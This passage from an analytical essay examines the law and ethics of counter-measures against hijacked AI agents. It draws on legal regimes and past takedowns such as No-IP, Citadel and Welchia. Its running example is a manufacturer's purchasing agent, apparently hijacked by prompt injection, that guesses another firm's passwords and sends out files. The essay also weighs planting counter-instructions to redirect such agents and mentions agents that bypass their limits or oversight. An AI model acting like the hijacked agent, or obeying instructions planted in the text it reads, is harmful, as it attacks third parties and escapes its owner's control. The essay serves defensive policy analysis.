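Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is, by definition, outside government supervision. The company would then lose its best argument for immunity, even though nobody there chose what the agent did. The company might try to recover the cost from the agent's developer, but success would depend on their contract and on whether the developer had described the agent's limits honestly.

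The government itself may be hard to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally lets people sue it for negligence by federal employees, but not by independent contractors, and excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Crowell expects autonomous tools to make companies more likely to exceed their approvals, and to forfeit bonds or face lawsuits "at machine speed". Insurers may influence companies more than the memorandum does, since a company that can't insure its agents against such claims may decide to keep a person in control.

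### Japan and France

Japan gave these powers to public officials. In May 2025 its parliament passed two active cyber defense laws that let specially designated police officers enter and neutralize servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to do the same against especially sophisticated and organized attacks from outside Japan. The government is introducing the system in stages through 2027.

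Officials normally need advance approval from a new independent commission, but in an emergency they may act first and notify it afterward. They must also consult the foreign minister before entering a server in another country. The same legislation lets the government analyze data such as internet addresses from communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the contents of messages. Operators of essential infrastructure must report intrusions. Companies supply information under the legislation, but it does not authorize them to hack anyone.

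The American program has no equivalent of Japan's independent commission. Its two directors work for the departments that run it, and a judge is involved only if another law requires it. Japan's approach may be slower, and it depends on the government recruiting enough skilled officers. The American program is meant to address a shortage of such officers.

Since 2013, France's Defense Code has allowed government services to enter the systems an attack comes from, in order to investigate and neutralize it, if the attack threatens the country's security, its military or economic strength, or its capacity to survive. The prime minister sets the conditions. Police and prosecutors handle lesser attacks.

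French companies have still helped with disruptive operations. In 2023 the security company Sekoia took control of an abandoned internet address that many computers infected with the PlugX malware were still contacting. Sekoia worked out how to make the malware delete itself, but sending the command would have changed thousands of machines belonging to other people. It offered the method to national authorities, which often lack the skill to develop one themselves, and let each decide whether to use it. The Paris prosecutor's office began an operation with the French police in July 2024, and the FBI used the same technique to remove PlugX from American computers.

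### Why countermeasures in international law belong to states

In international law, "countermeasure" has a narrower meaning than in computer security. It is an act that would normally violate one state's obligations to another, but is lawful because the other state broke international law first. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. The injured state may act only to make the other state stop its violation or repair the harm, not to punish it. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve the use of force. Before acting, the injured state must normally demand that the other state comply, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

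A company can't take countermeasures on its own because the obligations are between states. If Russia violated American sovereignty, it would owe a duty to the United States, not to a parts distributor in Ohio. The distributor also can't negotiate with Russia or decide how much diplomatic risk the United States should accept. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, therefore reserves countermeasures for injured states.

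A state can use a contractor to carry out its countermeasure, but the contractor's conduct then counts as the state's own. Because the August memorandum requires government control, a foreign government could hold the United States responsible if a participating company followed its instructions and broke into the wrong server. Washington couldn't dismiss the break-in as a private crime.

The memorandum's presumption that a criminal group isn't run by a foreign state also makes countermeasures harder to invoke. If no state is responsible for the group's attacks, the United States may have no violation by a state to respond to. It could accuse the country where the group operates of failing to stop it, but governments disagree about how far international law requires them to prevent cyberattacks from their territory.

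Washington would then need another justification for entering a server there. The host country's consent is the safest. A state can also plead necessity when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The experts who advised Japan's government thought necessity would be easier to invoke than countermeasures. It might justify entering a server that was being used to shut down hospitals, but probably not one used to send fake invoices.

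Some governments would say that a small intrusion needs no justification. Britain has argued that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty through a cyber operation, so an operation is lawful unless it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervening in a state's internal affairs. France considers that entering French systems without permission can violate its sovereignty. If an American company secretly copied files from a criminal's server in Paris, it might be acting lawfully under Britain's interpretation of international law, while under France's interpretation the American government might be violating French sovereignty.

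## Harm to bystanders

Counter-measures have hurt people who took no part in an attack, even when the defender acted legally. In 2014, Microsoft cut off another company's legitimate customers while acting under a court order. In 2003, someone released a worm to repair other people's computers without their permission, and it slowed the networks of an airline and several government agencies. The best-documented cases predate AI agents, but counter-measures against agents can harm bystanders for the same reasons.

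### Shared infrastructure: the No-IP seizure

Internet providers can change a home computer's internet address. No-IP, a company in Reno, Nevada, gives customers a fixed name, called a hostname, that always leads to their current address. People use hostnames to reach security cameras, office computers and game servers. Criminals also used them so that computers infected with either of two malware programs could keep finding the machines that controlled them.

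Microsoft sued No-IP in June 2014. Its lawyer Richard Boscovich wrote that Microsoft had detected this malware more than 7.4 million times in a year. On June 26, without No-IP's knowledge, a federal judge in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious hostnames and let all other traffic through. But when it took over on June 30, its servers couldn't handle the traffic, and legitimate hostnames stopped working too.

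Microsoft and No-IP disagreed about almost everything else. The table draws on the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014), Microsoft's statement in Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014), and No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014).

| | Microsoft's account | No-IP's account |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hostnames | More than 18,400 | A little over 2,000 of those still active |
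| Legitimate users cut off | "Some customers" | 1.8 million customers, with nearly 5 million hostnames |
| Service restored | By 6 a.m. on July 1 | Within a day of Microsoft returning the domains on July 2 and 3 |
| Warnings before the suit | No-IP had failed to act on numerous published reports of abuse | Microsoft never contacted No-IP |

Microsoft was wrong about when service returned. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that the last users got back online after nearly a week. On the first day, No-IP counted about four million hostnames offline, more than 200 times the number of malicious hostnames on Microsoft's list and about 2,000 times the number that No-IP found still active.

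No-IP (2014) later described some of the people affected. A graduate student's newly published game, which relied on No-IP, stopped working. Users gave it bad reviews, and Apple took almost a week to approve his fix. Another customer could no longer check on his aging father through the family's security cameras. According to court papers quoted by a reader on the SANS Internet Storm Center site, No-IP "will suffer no harm" because it had no known income from its free service. But No-IP says the seized domains also served paying customers. The argument also leaves out what free users could lose.

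The seizure did some good. EFF criticized Microsoft's methods but acknowledged that the botnets went down. Microsoft could probably have achieved much of this by asking No-IP to act. When the companies settled in July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and said it had taken "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence.

CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on botnet takedowns* (2014) contrasts the No-IP case with Microsoft's earlier seizures of domains that only botnets used. AI accounts and rented machines are often more like No-IP's domains, because an attacker shares them with their rightful user. Closing one can interrupt that user's work, just as shutting off Drift interrupted work at firms that had lost no data. A model provider or cloud host can check what else an account is doing before closing it, but an outsider like the parts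 distributor can't, and may not realize that anyone else depends on the account.

### Mistaken identity: the Citadel takedown

Citadel was malware that recorded keystrokes to steal bank passwords. In June 2013 Microsoft, working with banks and the FBI, seized more than 4,000 domains that Citadel used and redirected them to its own sinkhole. According to The Register's *Microsoft borks botnet takedown in Citadel snafu* (2013), more than 300 of these domains already led to sinkholes run by abuse.ch, a Swiss project that tracks malware. After asking other researchers, abuse.ch estimated that researchers had controlled nearly 1,000 of the seized domains, about a quarter.

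Microsoft had made a similar mistake in 2012 while taking down another botnet, Zeus. At the time, it could say that it had no easy way to tell researchers' domains from criminals'. But by 2013, abuse.ch had set up a private registry of sinkholes for police and security organizations to consult.

The mistake put the owners of infected computers most at risk. abuse.ch had been passing the addresses of infected machines to the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that warned the networks those machines were on. The seizure cut off this information. Jisc's *citadel* (2013), a notice to British universities, warned that a drop in reported infections might only mean that researchers could see fewer of them. A university that missed the notice might have thought its computers were clean.

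Microsoft estimated in *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) that it had freed at least two million computers from criminals' control. Some of them may already have been contacting researchers' sinkholes, in which case the criminals had lost at least one way to reach them before Microsoft acted. According to iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*, Boscovich promised to share data with researchers and coordinate better in future, so the gap in warnings may have been short.

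Microsoft also sent infected computers new settings that let them reach antivirus websites again and replaced the criminals' backup domains with Microsoft's own. This probably helped the owners, but abuse.ch objected that changing people's computers without their consent could be illegal in many countries.

Defenders can mistake a researcher's sinkhole for a criminal's server because infected machines keep contacting it. They can just as easily mistake a hijacked agent for an attacker's own, and *Hack back or step back?* (Schaeffer, Spicer and Olson, 2025) identifies this risk for any hijacked system. Honeypots for agents could also lead to mistakes, since one company's defensive agent could find stolen files on another company's decoy server and attack the server.

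A registry could prevent some of these mistakes if defenders checked it. Because agents act so fast, defenders' software would have to check it automatically before taking any disruptive step. The registry would also have to stay private, or attackers could use it to avoid every sinkhole and honeypot listed. A registry wouldn't protect the manufacturer, which doesn't know that anyone has hijacked its purchasing agent and so has nothing to register.

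### Code that spreads: Welchia and BrickerBot

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. A week later someone released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, installed Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. It also scanned the network for more computers to enter, and this scanning did most of the damage.

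The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, but it was still testing Microsoft's fix when Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster, reached its network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 computers nearly came to a standstill. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy captain called the incident "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

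Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* (2003). In Kentucky, Welchia interfered with state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support (CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*). It also shut down cash machines at two financial institutions (ATM Marketplace's *Invasion on ATM OS shut down machines in August*, 2003). That September, the State Department's visa-checking system failed for nine hours, during which no US embassy or consulate could issue a visa. Officials had found Welchia at one facility but did not publicly name it as the cause, according to ESJ's *State Department blames Welchia virus for shutdown* (2003).

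Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The worm's author could not stop it or limit it to networks with spare capacity. If a repair program copies itself to ten machines and each new copy does the same, the fifth round alone produces 100,000 copies, all scanning for more machines.

After criminals used hacked cameras and routers to overwhelm large websites in 2016, a hacker calling himself Janit0r set out to remove insecure devices from the internet. He meant his program, BrickerBot, to disable the devices it entered, though he said it tried to secure them first and that destroying them was "plan B", according to Silicon UK. Plan B overwrote a device's memory with random data, and sometimes even a factory reset could not restore it. Janit0r made unconfirmed claims that BrickerBot had disabled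 two million devices by April 2017 and more than ten million by the time he retired that December.

In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian telephone company, lost their internet connections when their modems failed, and some waited 12 days for a replacement. Loeb (2017), in *Did an IoT Device War Take Down Sierra Tel?*, suggests that BrickerBot and a rival botnet may have been fighting over the modems. Janit0r also claimed responsibility for more than 60,000 outages at two state-owned Indian internet providers that July, as Loeb (2017) reported. That claim rests on Janit0r's word, because the companies never said publicly who was behind the attack, as Bose writes in *Was it BrickerBot?*.

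Janit0r said he stopped partly because his attacks were making other people's warnings look exaggerated. Researchers would announce a dangerous new botnet, and he would shrink it before the public saw any harm (SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*). *Hacking Back unpacked* (Soesanto, 2021) describes a milder example from 2018, when a Russian server administrator known as Alexey broke into more than 100,000 routers and added a rule blocking access from outside the owner's local network. The break-ins were still illegal, but the routers kept working.

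A defensive agent could harm bystanders as Welchia did if its owner gave it the tools to enter other machines and told it to remove an attacker's software wherever it found any. A counter-instruction can also spread if the purchasing agent saves it or passes it to the agent that compares shipping prices. The distributor could limit the disruption by including its own website's name and an expiry time in the counter-instruction, although the agents might ignore both.

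### Retaliation that lands elsewhere: Blue Security

Blue Security, an Israeli start-up, ran an anti-spam service whose users reported junk email through a program called Blue Frog. If a spammer refused to remove them from his list, all their computers sent opt-out requests to the website he was advertising. *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds* (Singel, 2006) reports that the company had about 500,000 users and said it had persuaded six of the ten largest spam operations to remove its users from their lists.

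Lawyers and activists disagreed about whether this was legal. The law professor Peter Swire, who joined the company's advisory board, argued that American law allowed it because each user sent one request for each piece of spam. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought the company broke computer crime laws by having users put opt-out requests in order forms.

On May 2, 2006, a spammer known as PharmaMaster flooded Blue Security's servers and made its home page unreachable outside Israel. To keep users informed, Blue Security directed visitors to its blog on TypePad, a service run by Six Apart. The attack then spread to TypePad, and about 10 million blogs there and on its sister service LiveJournal were offline or barely reachable for several hours, according to Evers (2006). The spammer also disrupted hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers at Tucows, a domain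 registrar.

Blue Security closed its service two weeks later, because its chief executive, Eran Reshef, feared that continuing would bring down major websites. The attacks continued anyway. The company had hired Prolexic, a firm that protects websites from floods of traffic, so the attackers targeted the company that directed visitors to Prolexic's clients. Krebs reported in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* (2006) that this knocked about 2,000 businesses offline.

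Reshef told Tech Monitor (2006) that blaming his company, Blue Security, for the TypePad outage was "like blaming the victim of a crime". The spammer was the main culprit, but Blue Security knew it was under attack when it sent its visitors to TypePad, and Six Apart could not reach the company because of a public holiday in Israel. A warning would have given Six Apart time to prepare or refuse.

An attacker with many agents can retaliate against a defender's cloud host, customers and suppliers at the same time. If the distributor plants text that wastes the attacker's money, he may respond by attacking the company that hosts the distributor's website, along with every other business on the same servers. Revoking a credential can also provoke an attacker, as with the Shai-Hulud worms, but it takes away some of his access, while merely annoying him leaves him just as able to retaliate.

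### Bystanders in the purchasing-agent case

The number of bystanders depends on facts that the defender often doesn't know. The estimates below use invented but plausible figures.

| Response | Assumption | Bystanders | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distributor blocks the address of the manufacturer's rented machine | The host shares the address among 40 customers, and two others also buy from the distributor | 3 firms, including the manufacturer | Within minutes |
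| The model provider closes the manufacturer's whole account | The account also runs a chatbot that serves 400 people a day, and an appeal takes two days | The manufacturer and about 800 of its customers | After the appeal, though some customers may have gone elsewhere |
| The manufacturer breaks into the server that received its supplier file and wipes it | There is a 30 percent chance that the server belongs to a small web host with 150 customers | 151 businesses if it does, none if it belongs to the attacker | Only from backups |

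Wiping the server would have a 30% chance of harming 151 businesses, or about 45 on average, which is fewer than the 801 bystanders that closing the account would harm. But most of the 801 would only have to phone the manufacturer or wait for an answer, while each of the 151 could lose its website and records. The average is also an incomplete measure of the risk, because the manufacturer would harm either all 151 businesses or none.

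Blocking only the purchasing agent's key would leave the chatbot running. The manufacturer could ask the server's host to save a copy and disconnect the machine. If the server turned out to belong to a web hosting company, that company's customers would still go offline, but the host could restore their sites from the copy.

### Who pays

Bystanders have had little success recovering their losses. Microsoft and No-IP settled confidentially, The Register (2014) reported, and Microsoft's public statement expressed regret to No-IP's customers but offered them no money. The public award in the case went to Microsoft, which won $750,000 from the two men it accused over the malware, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft had described them as Kuwaiti and Algerian nationals, so it may have struggled to collect.

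A No-IP customer would have faced several obstacles in suing Microsoft. A judge had approved the seizure. Few customers could have shown the $5,000 loss that the CFAA usually requires, and American courts often refuse to make a careless defendant pay strangers for purely financial losses. Customers could have tried a class action, but their losses differed widely. Air Canada could not sue the Welchia worm's author, who was unknown. Six Apart knew that Blue Security had redirected its own visitors to Six Apart's servers, but a court might have decided that the spammer's deliberate attack was the real cause of the outage.

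*Governing Private Sector Self-Help in Cyberspace* (Hoffman and Nyikos, 2018) points out that companies under attack often shift risk to people who understand it less and may not know they bear it. It suggests making defenders liable for the harm they cause, requiring licenses for riskier measures and using insurers to encourage caution. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that didn't check who else used a server before disabling it. But policies commonly exclude deliberate or illegal acts, so insurance would be more useful for lawful mistakes, such as closing the wrong account, than for hack-back.

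Bonds could give bystanders a more reliable source of compensation, but existing ones mainly protect other people. The bond behind a restraining order protects the parties it restrains. In the No-IP case, those parties included No-IP but not its customers. Companies may also have to post a bond under the August 2026 memorandum, but that bond does not guarantee payment to people they harm.

Bonds can also be tiny. A year before the No-IP case, the same judge set a bond of $1,000 per defendant in an unrelated suit, *Stirling Mortimer Global Property Fund PCC Limited v. Roberts* (2013). Hogan-Burney and Ramsey defend bonds of up to $250,000 for infrastructure that only criminals use. Even a bond of that size would have come to about 14 cents for each of No-IP's 1.8 million affected customers.

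A court could instead base the bond on the number of people who share the infrastructure, and let any of them claim from it. At $20 per customer, Microsoft would have had to post $36 million before seizing No-IP's domains, giving it a strong reason to contact No-IP first. The parts distributor could never raise that much, so it would have to choose a narrower measure or ask the police to act.

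## The ethics of acting against attackers

Legal permission doesn't make a counter-measure right. Microsoft had a court order when it took over No-IP's domains, but some innocent users still lost service for almost a week. Philosophers who write about hacking back usually start from the ethics of defending people against violence, which sets four conditions. The threat must be real, and the force used must be necessary to stop it, be proportionate, and spare the innocent. Some of these conditions apply differently to attacks by AI agents, which mostly threaten data, money and service.

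### The conditions for defensive force

In *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (2004), the philosopher Kenneth Himma combines the usual conditions in a "Defense Principle", which permits a person to use force against an attack if the force is proportionate, nothing less would repel the attack or prevent the harm, and only the people responsible are likely to suffer.

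Himma adds a "Necessity Principle" for harm to people who are not attacking anyone. In his example, a man stands on an absent neighbor's land and throws firebombs at a house with a child inside. The child's mother may run onto that land to stop him because she is likely to succeed, she has no other way to stop him, and the child's life matters far more than the neighbor's right to keep people off the land.

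The two principles allow different amounts of harm. Suppose an attack would cost the parts distributor $50,000. Under the Defense Principle, stopping it in a way that costs the attacker $40,000 could be proportionate. Under the Necessity Principle, imposing the same loss on a bystander would be wrong, because the distributor would save only slightly more than the bystander lost. Imposing a $500 loss on the bystander might be acceptable.

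The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrates necessity in *Self-Defense* (1991). A man who hates you chases you around a meadow in a truck, and you have an antitank gun. You may blow up the truck unless threatening to fire would stop him. Blocking an address is often the equivalent of that threat, so the distributor should try it before doing anything to the machine behind the address.

### Which conditions carry over to computers

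The requirement of a real threat also applies here, and it rules out much of what people call hacking back. In *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin examines six common arguments about the practice without taking a side. He compares pursuing a hacker after an attack to shooting at a fleeing robber, which has more to do with justice than with self-defense. An agent that is guessing the distributor's passwords is a present threat. The server that received the manufacturer's supplier file may not be, unless the agent is still sending it files or the thief is using it for something else.

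Proportionality also applies to defending computers, and it is usually easier to satisfy there than in defending a life, because stopping a program does much less harm than killing someone. Thomson holds that you may not kill a man to stop him from taking your wallet, even if he is a villain. But a defender who interrupts a program to protect his files causes one loss of property or service to prevent another.

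In *Active Cyber Defense* (2014), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and the philosopher Bradley Strawser compare computer security with air defense. When Israel's Iron Dome system shoots down a rocket, the debris could injure someone below. They think this risk is justifiable if the interception protects many more people from much greater harm. They argue that if a defender may sometimes risk physically injuring innocent people, he may also sometimes risk temporarily harming their property.

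Denning and Strawser point out that the owner of a disabled computer will usually get it back and can receive compensation. They make an exception for computers that run life support or power grids, and warn against acting when nobody can reasonably estimate the effects. Their argument is less convincing if compensation is possible only in theory, as it was for most of No-IP's customers. A defender who justifies a bystander's loss on the grounds that it can be compensated should be prepared to pay that compensation.

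Their best example is the 2011 takedown of Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers that stole passwords and financial information. With a court's permission, a nonprofit replaced the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent the malware a command to stop. The malware started again whenever an owner restarted an infected computer, so the servers repeated the command each time. Officials left the malware in place, partly because removing it might have damaged the computers, and owners could remove it later with a Microsoft tool. The officials stopped the harmful program while leaving the rest of each machine working, which is also a good aim for someone facing a hijacked agent.

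### The owner of a hijacked agent

The manufacturer did not choose to attack the distributor, but its agent is doing so. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases involving people. Thomson changes her truck example so that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. She thinks you may still blow up the truck, because the driver will otherwise kill you, and his innocence doesn't change that. She also thinks that if a villain pushes a man off a cliff toward you, and he will crush you unless you move your awning and deflect him onto the road below, you may move it.

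According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), Michael Otsuka denies that we have a right to kill bystanders, people who threaten us only as falling objects, or attackers who are not responsible for their actions, such as someone under mind control. He sees no morally important difference between them, since none is responsible for the danger. Suppose you may not blow up a runaway trolley if the blast will kill someone standing beside it. Otsuka doesn't see why you could blow it up if that person were trapped inside, or why you could destroy a falling person in midair. Some people reject his starting point and think you may blow up the trolley. The post describes Otsuka's conclusion as counterintuitive.

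The hijacked agent resembles the driver or the person under mind control, but the innocent party here is its owner, the manufacturer. Stopping the agent doesn't kill anyone at the manufacturer, so Otsuka's objection to lethal force doesn't rule it out. Even if the manufacturer is as morally protected as a bystander, the Necessity Principle allows the distributor to do it a small harm to prevent a much larger one. Thomson's view supports the same conclusion more directly, since a person who may kill an innocent attacker to save his own life may presumably interrupt an innocent company's program to prevent a serious loss.

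The two views would differ more over a more destructive measure. If the distributor could save $50,000 only by destroying $40,000 worth of the manufacturer's property, it would matter whether the manufacturer counted as an innocent attacker or a bystander. It is more plausible to treat the running agent as the threat and everything else on the machine as a bystander's property, since the contracts stored there play no part in guessing passwords. The distributor would then be allowed to stop the agent but not to delete the contracts.

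The manufacturer may not be entirely innocent. Lin discusses a public health argument that compares infected computers to people who spread a disease and may need treatment against their will. On this argument, owners who neglect well-known risks bear some responsibility for what happens to them. The manufacturer let one agent read strangers' emails, use the supplier database and run programs, despite repeated warnings about prompt injection. But Lin notes that blaming owners is hard to reconcile with the objection to blaming victims that he makes elsewhere. In this case, the distributor might have had weak passwords, too. Carelessness could make it fairer for the manufacturer to bear the harm of an interruption, but it wouldn't justify destroying its files.

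Thomson also describes three ways of wrongly killing a bystander to save yourself. You might divert a trolley toward him, use his body to stop it, or knock him off a narrow bridge as you run away. Each has a milder equivalent in computer security. Blue Security redirected an attack toward TypePad. A defender who takes over a hijacked agent to search for its attacker uses the owner's machine as a tool. A defender who wipes a shared server destroys its other customers' data. These harms are usually much smaller than death, so a great enough benefit might sometimes justify them, but having been attacked first is not enough justification.

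The owner's innocence also matters when defenders use bait. Denning and Strawser describe how the Georgian government let a Russia-based hacker steal a file containing spyware, which photographed him through his webcam. They think he brought this on himself by stealing the file. If a hijacked purchasing agent took the same bait, the spyware would photograph the manufacturer's staff, who had stolen nothing.

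### How much a defender has to know

Himma adds that anyone relying on a moral principle that permits harm must have adequate reason to believe its conditions are met. He applies this requirement to "invasive tracebacks", in which a victim enters other people's machines to follow an attack to its source. Tracing doesn't repel an attack, and the tracing tools of 2004 worked only while the attack continued. He therefore thinks the Defense Principle can't justify tracing and only the Necessity Principle could.

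Himma concludes that private tracebacks, which follow an attack through other people's machines, are wrong except in unusual circumstances. He accepts that catching a criminal is worth a small trespass and that the police are usually too slow to trace the attack. But a traceback is unlikely to succeed against a competent attacker, who works through several machines. If a defender had, hypothetically, a 50 percent chance of following the trail through each machine, he would have only about a 3 percent chance of getting through five (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The defender also can't estimate the chance of a disaster, such as entering a North Korean government computer and worsening a nuclear dispute.

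Himma reaches a similar conclusion about more aggressive measures in *Targeting the innocent* (2004), because a victim usually can't reliably predict their consequences. He and the security engineer David Dittrich also include an evidence requirement in *Active Response to Computer Intrusions*. In the Honeynet Project's *No, Executing Offensive Actions Against Our Adversaries Really Does Have High Risk* (2012), Dittrich later complained that people rush to simple comparisons with self-defense and leave out responsibility and accountability.

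The argument about disasters could rule out almost any action, because a defender can't calculate the exact chance that even a complaint to a cloud host will start an international crisis. It is more reasonable to require that he understand the likely effects and have some way to limit the serious ones. Himma also restricted his conclusion to private parties and the tracing technology of the time, and expected better tools to make some tracebacks justifiable.

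The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens a different part of Himma's case. He believed that victims had no reliable way to identify attackers except a traceback. But Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source of that attack by comparing evidence, and neither broke into the other's machines. If cooperation can identify an attacker, a traceback is no longer necessary. This won't always work, because many attackers will not contact their victims.

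In reply to demands for certainty, Lin argues that police may shoot a gunman without first finding out whether someone forced him to act. They only need to know that he is dangerous. By the same reasoning, the distributor may stop a password-guessing agent without knowing who is behind it. The argument doesn't justify wiping a distant server, because the defender also needs to know who else uses the server and whether wiping it will stop the attack.

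Proportionality also depends on how likely the harm is. If the agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking in and causing $50,000 of damage, the distributor's expected loss is $1,000. Preventing that loss might justify a $200 interruption to the manufacturer, but it would not justify $40,000 of destruction. Thomson deliberately leaves open what a defender may do when harm is only probable, as it is in most attacks on computers.

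Lin also argued in 2016 that hacking back differs from setting a booby trap because children and other innocent visitors don't unwittingly break through computer defenses. That is no longer a safe assumption, because the manufacturer doesn't know that its agent is attacking anyone, and OpenAI's staff didn't intend their agents to enter Hugging Face.

### Vigilantism and the absent state

Even a well-aimed countermeasure may be wrong if the defender has no authority to take it. Lin traces this objection to the social contract, in which people give up their freedom to use force against each other in return for the state's protection. A company that hacks back takes back a power it gave up, which critics call vigilantism.

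The usual reply is that the state hasn't provided the protection it owes. Lin suggests that if the state can't protect people from a particular threat, they may regain some of their power to defend themselves. He made this case more forcefully in a 2015 debate with the political scientist Heather Roff, *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?*, arguing that companies may be morally justified in striking back even if the law forbids it. Kello, in *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, calls the shortage of government protection a "sovereignty gap" and thinks passive defenses alone can't close it. Thumfart (2022) defends private active self-defense partly by arguing that people directly affected by a threat should have a role in responding to it.

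Lin distinguishes self-defense from vigilantism, which he describes as taking the law into one's own hands when a reliable legal remedy exists, or using more force than defense requires. By this definition, a company that acts against its attacker when it has no useful legal remedy isn't necessarily a vigilante. But the state's absence gives the company only a reason to defend itself, and no right to punish. Lin notes that even John Locke, who thought people could enforce morality before governments existed, did not allow lethal force against a fleeing thief.

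The state also does more against attackers than it did when Lin wrote. He quoted an FBI official who said in 2015 that the bureau often advised ransomware victims to pay. Since then, the FBI has removed malware from thousands of computers, and courts have helped companies take down large criminal networks. The FBI and the courts can't protect the distributor during a 20-minute attack, but the distributor's ordinary defenses usually can. The argument from the state's absence applies best to a persistent attacker whom the victim can't block and the authorities won't pursue.

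The political theorist James Pattison argued in 2020 that private firms may provide defensive measures but not offensive ones. Even if every firm hit the right target, he would still object that private protection favors customers who can pay for it and that private force is harder for the public to control. He wants governments to provide defensive security for people who can't afford it. He also warns that a purely defensive measure could be wrong if it diverted an attack to someone more vulnerable. If the distributor blocked an agent that then moved on to a small charity, sharing a warning would be an easy way to reduce that harm.

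Another answer to the state's absence is to delegate some of its power under rules. *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* (2023) finds the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act too open-ended and proposes that federal law enforcement approve each operation. Lin himself, in Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?*, says it is "much too premature" to allow hacking back, even if it isn't immoral. He wants a clear process for authorizing counterattacks or reviewing them afterward, with penalties for irresponsible ones.

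The American program of August 2026 requires officials to approve each operation, which answers much of the charge of vigilantism. Approval does less for bystanders in other countries, who have no vote in the United States and no guarantee of compensation. It also can't replace evidence, because wiping a server is no safer with two official signatures if neither the company nor the officials know who else uses it.

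### Testing four counter-measures

The table applies the four conditions to the purchasing-agent case.

| Counter-measure | Is there a real threat? | Is it necessary? | Is the harm proportionate? | Who else could suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer revokes its agent's database token | Yes, while the agent can copy files | Usually | Yes, if the work can wait | Customers who depend on the agent |
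| The distributor stops the visiting agent | Yes, while it is guessing passwords | Only if blocking isn't enough | Yes, if the agent can easily restart | The manufacturer, if genuine orders stop |
| A court transfers the domain receiving stolen files | Yes, if the thefts continue | Only if the service behind the domain won't act | Depends on who else uses it | Legitimate users of the domain |
| The manufacturer wipes the server holding its files | Perhaps not, if the theft is over | Rarely | Usually not, because the damage may be permanent | Anyone else who uses the server |

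Revoking the token is the easiest action to justify because the manufacturer is using its own authority to stop its own agent. The manufacturer's duty to the distributor is a reason to act quickly. Malware like Shai-Hulud is a reason to delay, but only if delaying doesn't leave others exposed to the attack.

Planting an instruction to stop the agent meets the necessity test if the distributor can't reliably block the agent, perhaps because the agent keeps changing addresses. The instruction should tell the agent only to leave the distributor's systems alone. Ordering it to shut down everything on its machine would harm the manufacturer unnecessarily.

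A judge's approval of a domain seizure doesn't correct errors in the list of users. Coreflood's control servers were a better target than No-IP's shared domains because criminals ran those servers for the botnet. If a domain also serves honest customers, the plaintiff should first ask the company behind it to remove only the criminal's part. The plaintiff may be justified in skipping that request to preserve secrecy if the company is working with the criminal, but not just because asking takes longer.

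Wiping the server is ordinarily unjustified, because the hosting provider could disconnect it instead. The case for acting against the server would be stronger if it were directing an attack on a hospital, the provider refused to help, and there were no other way to protect patients. Even then, disconnecting or disabling the controlling program would be better than erasing the whole machine, and a government would have a stronger claim to authority than the hospital's contractor.

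Software may have to take some of these steps too quickly to ask a person first. Denning and Strawser think an automatic defense that prevents an explosion is better than a human decision that comes too late. But they would forbid automation that creates too great a risk of wrongful harm, even where the defense is useless without it. A company could therefore let its defensive agent pause a suspicious session on the company's own systems, but not wipe someone else's server, however fast the attack was moving.

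### Where the positions agree

Lin, Himma, Denning and Strawser, and Pattison all allow for people defending their own systems. They also agree that possible harm to others matters and that acting beyond one's own network requires more justification. Denning and Strawser separate defense from retaliation, and Himma regards punishment as the state's job. Lin does mention retributive justice as a possible reason to hack back, but he accepts that reckless counterattacks are wrong.

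They disagree most clearly when a limited intrusion might work. Suppose the agent keeps getting into the distributor's systems from changing addresses, and neither the manufacturer nor its cloud host answers. The distributor's engineers could enter the rented machine and stop only the agent. Lin's arguments offer them the most support. Denning and Strawser might accept the small harm, but they assume that the defender has legal authority. Himma would ask how the engineers knew what else they might disrupt, and Pattison would not let a private firm do it. If the cloud host answered urgent complaints within minutes, the engineers would not need to break in.
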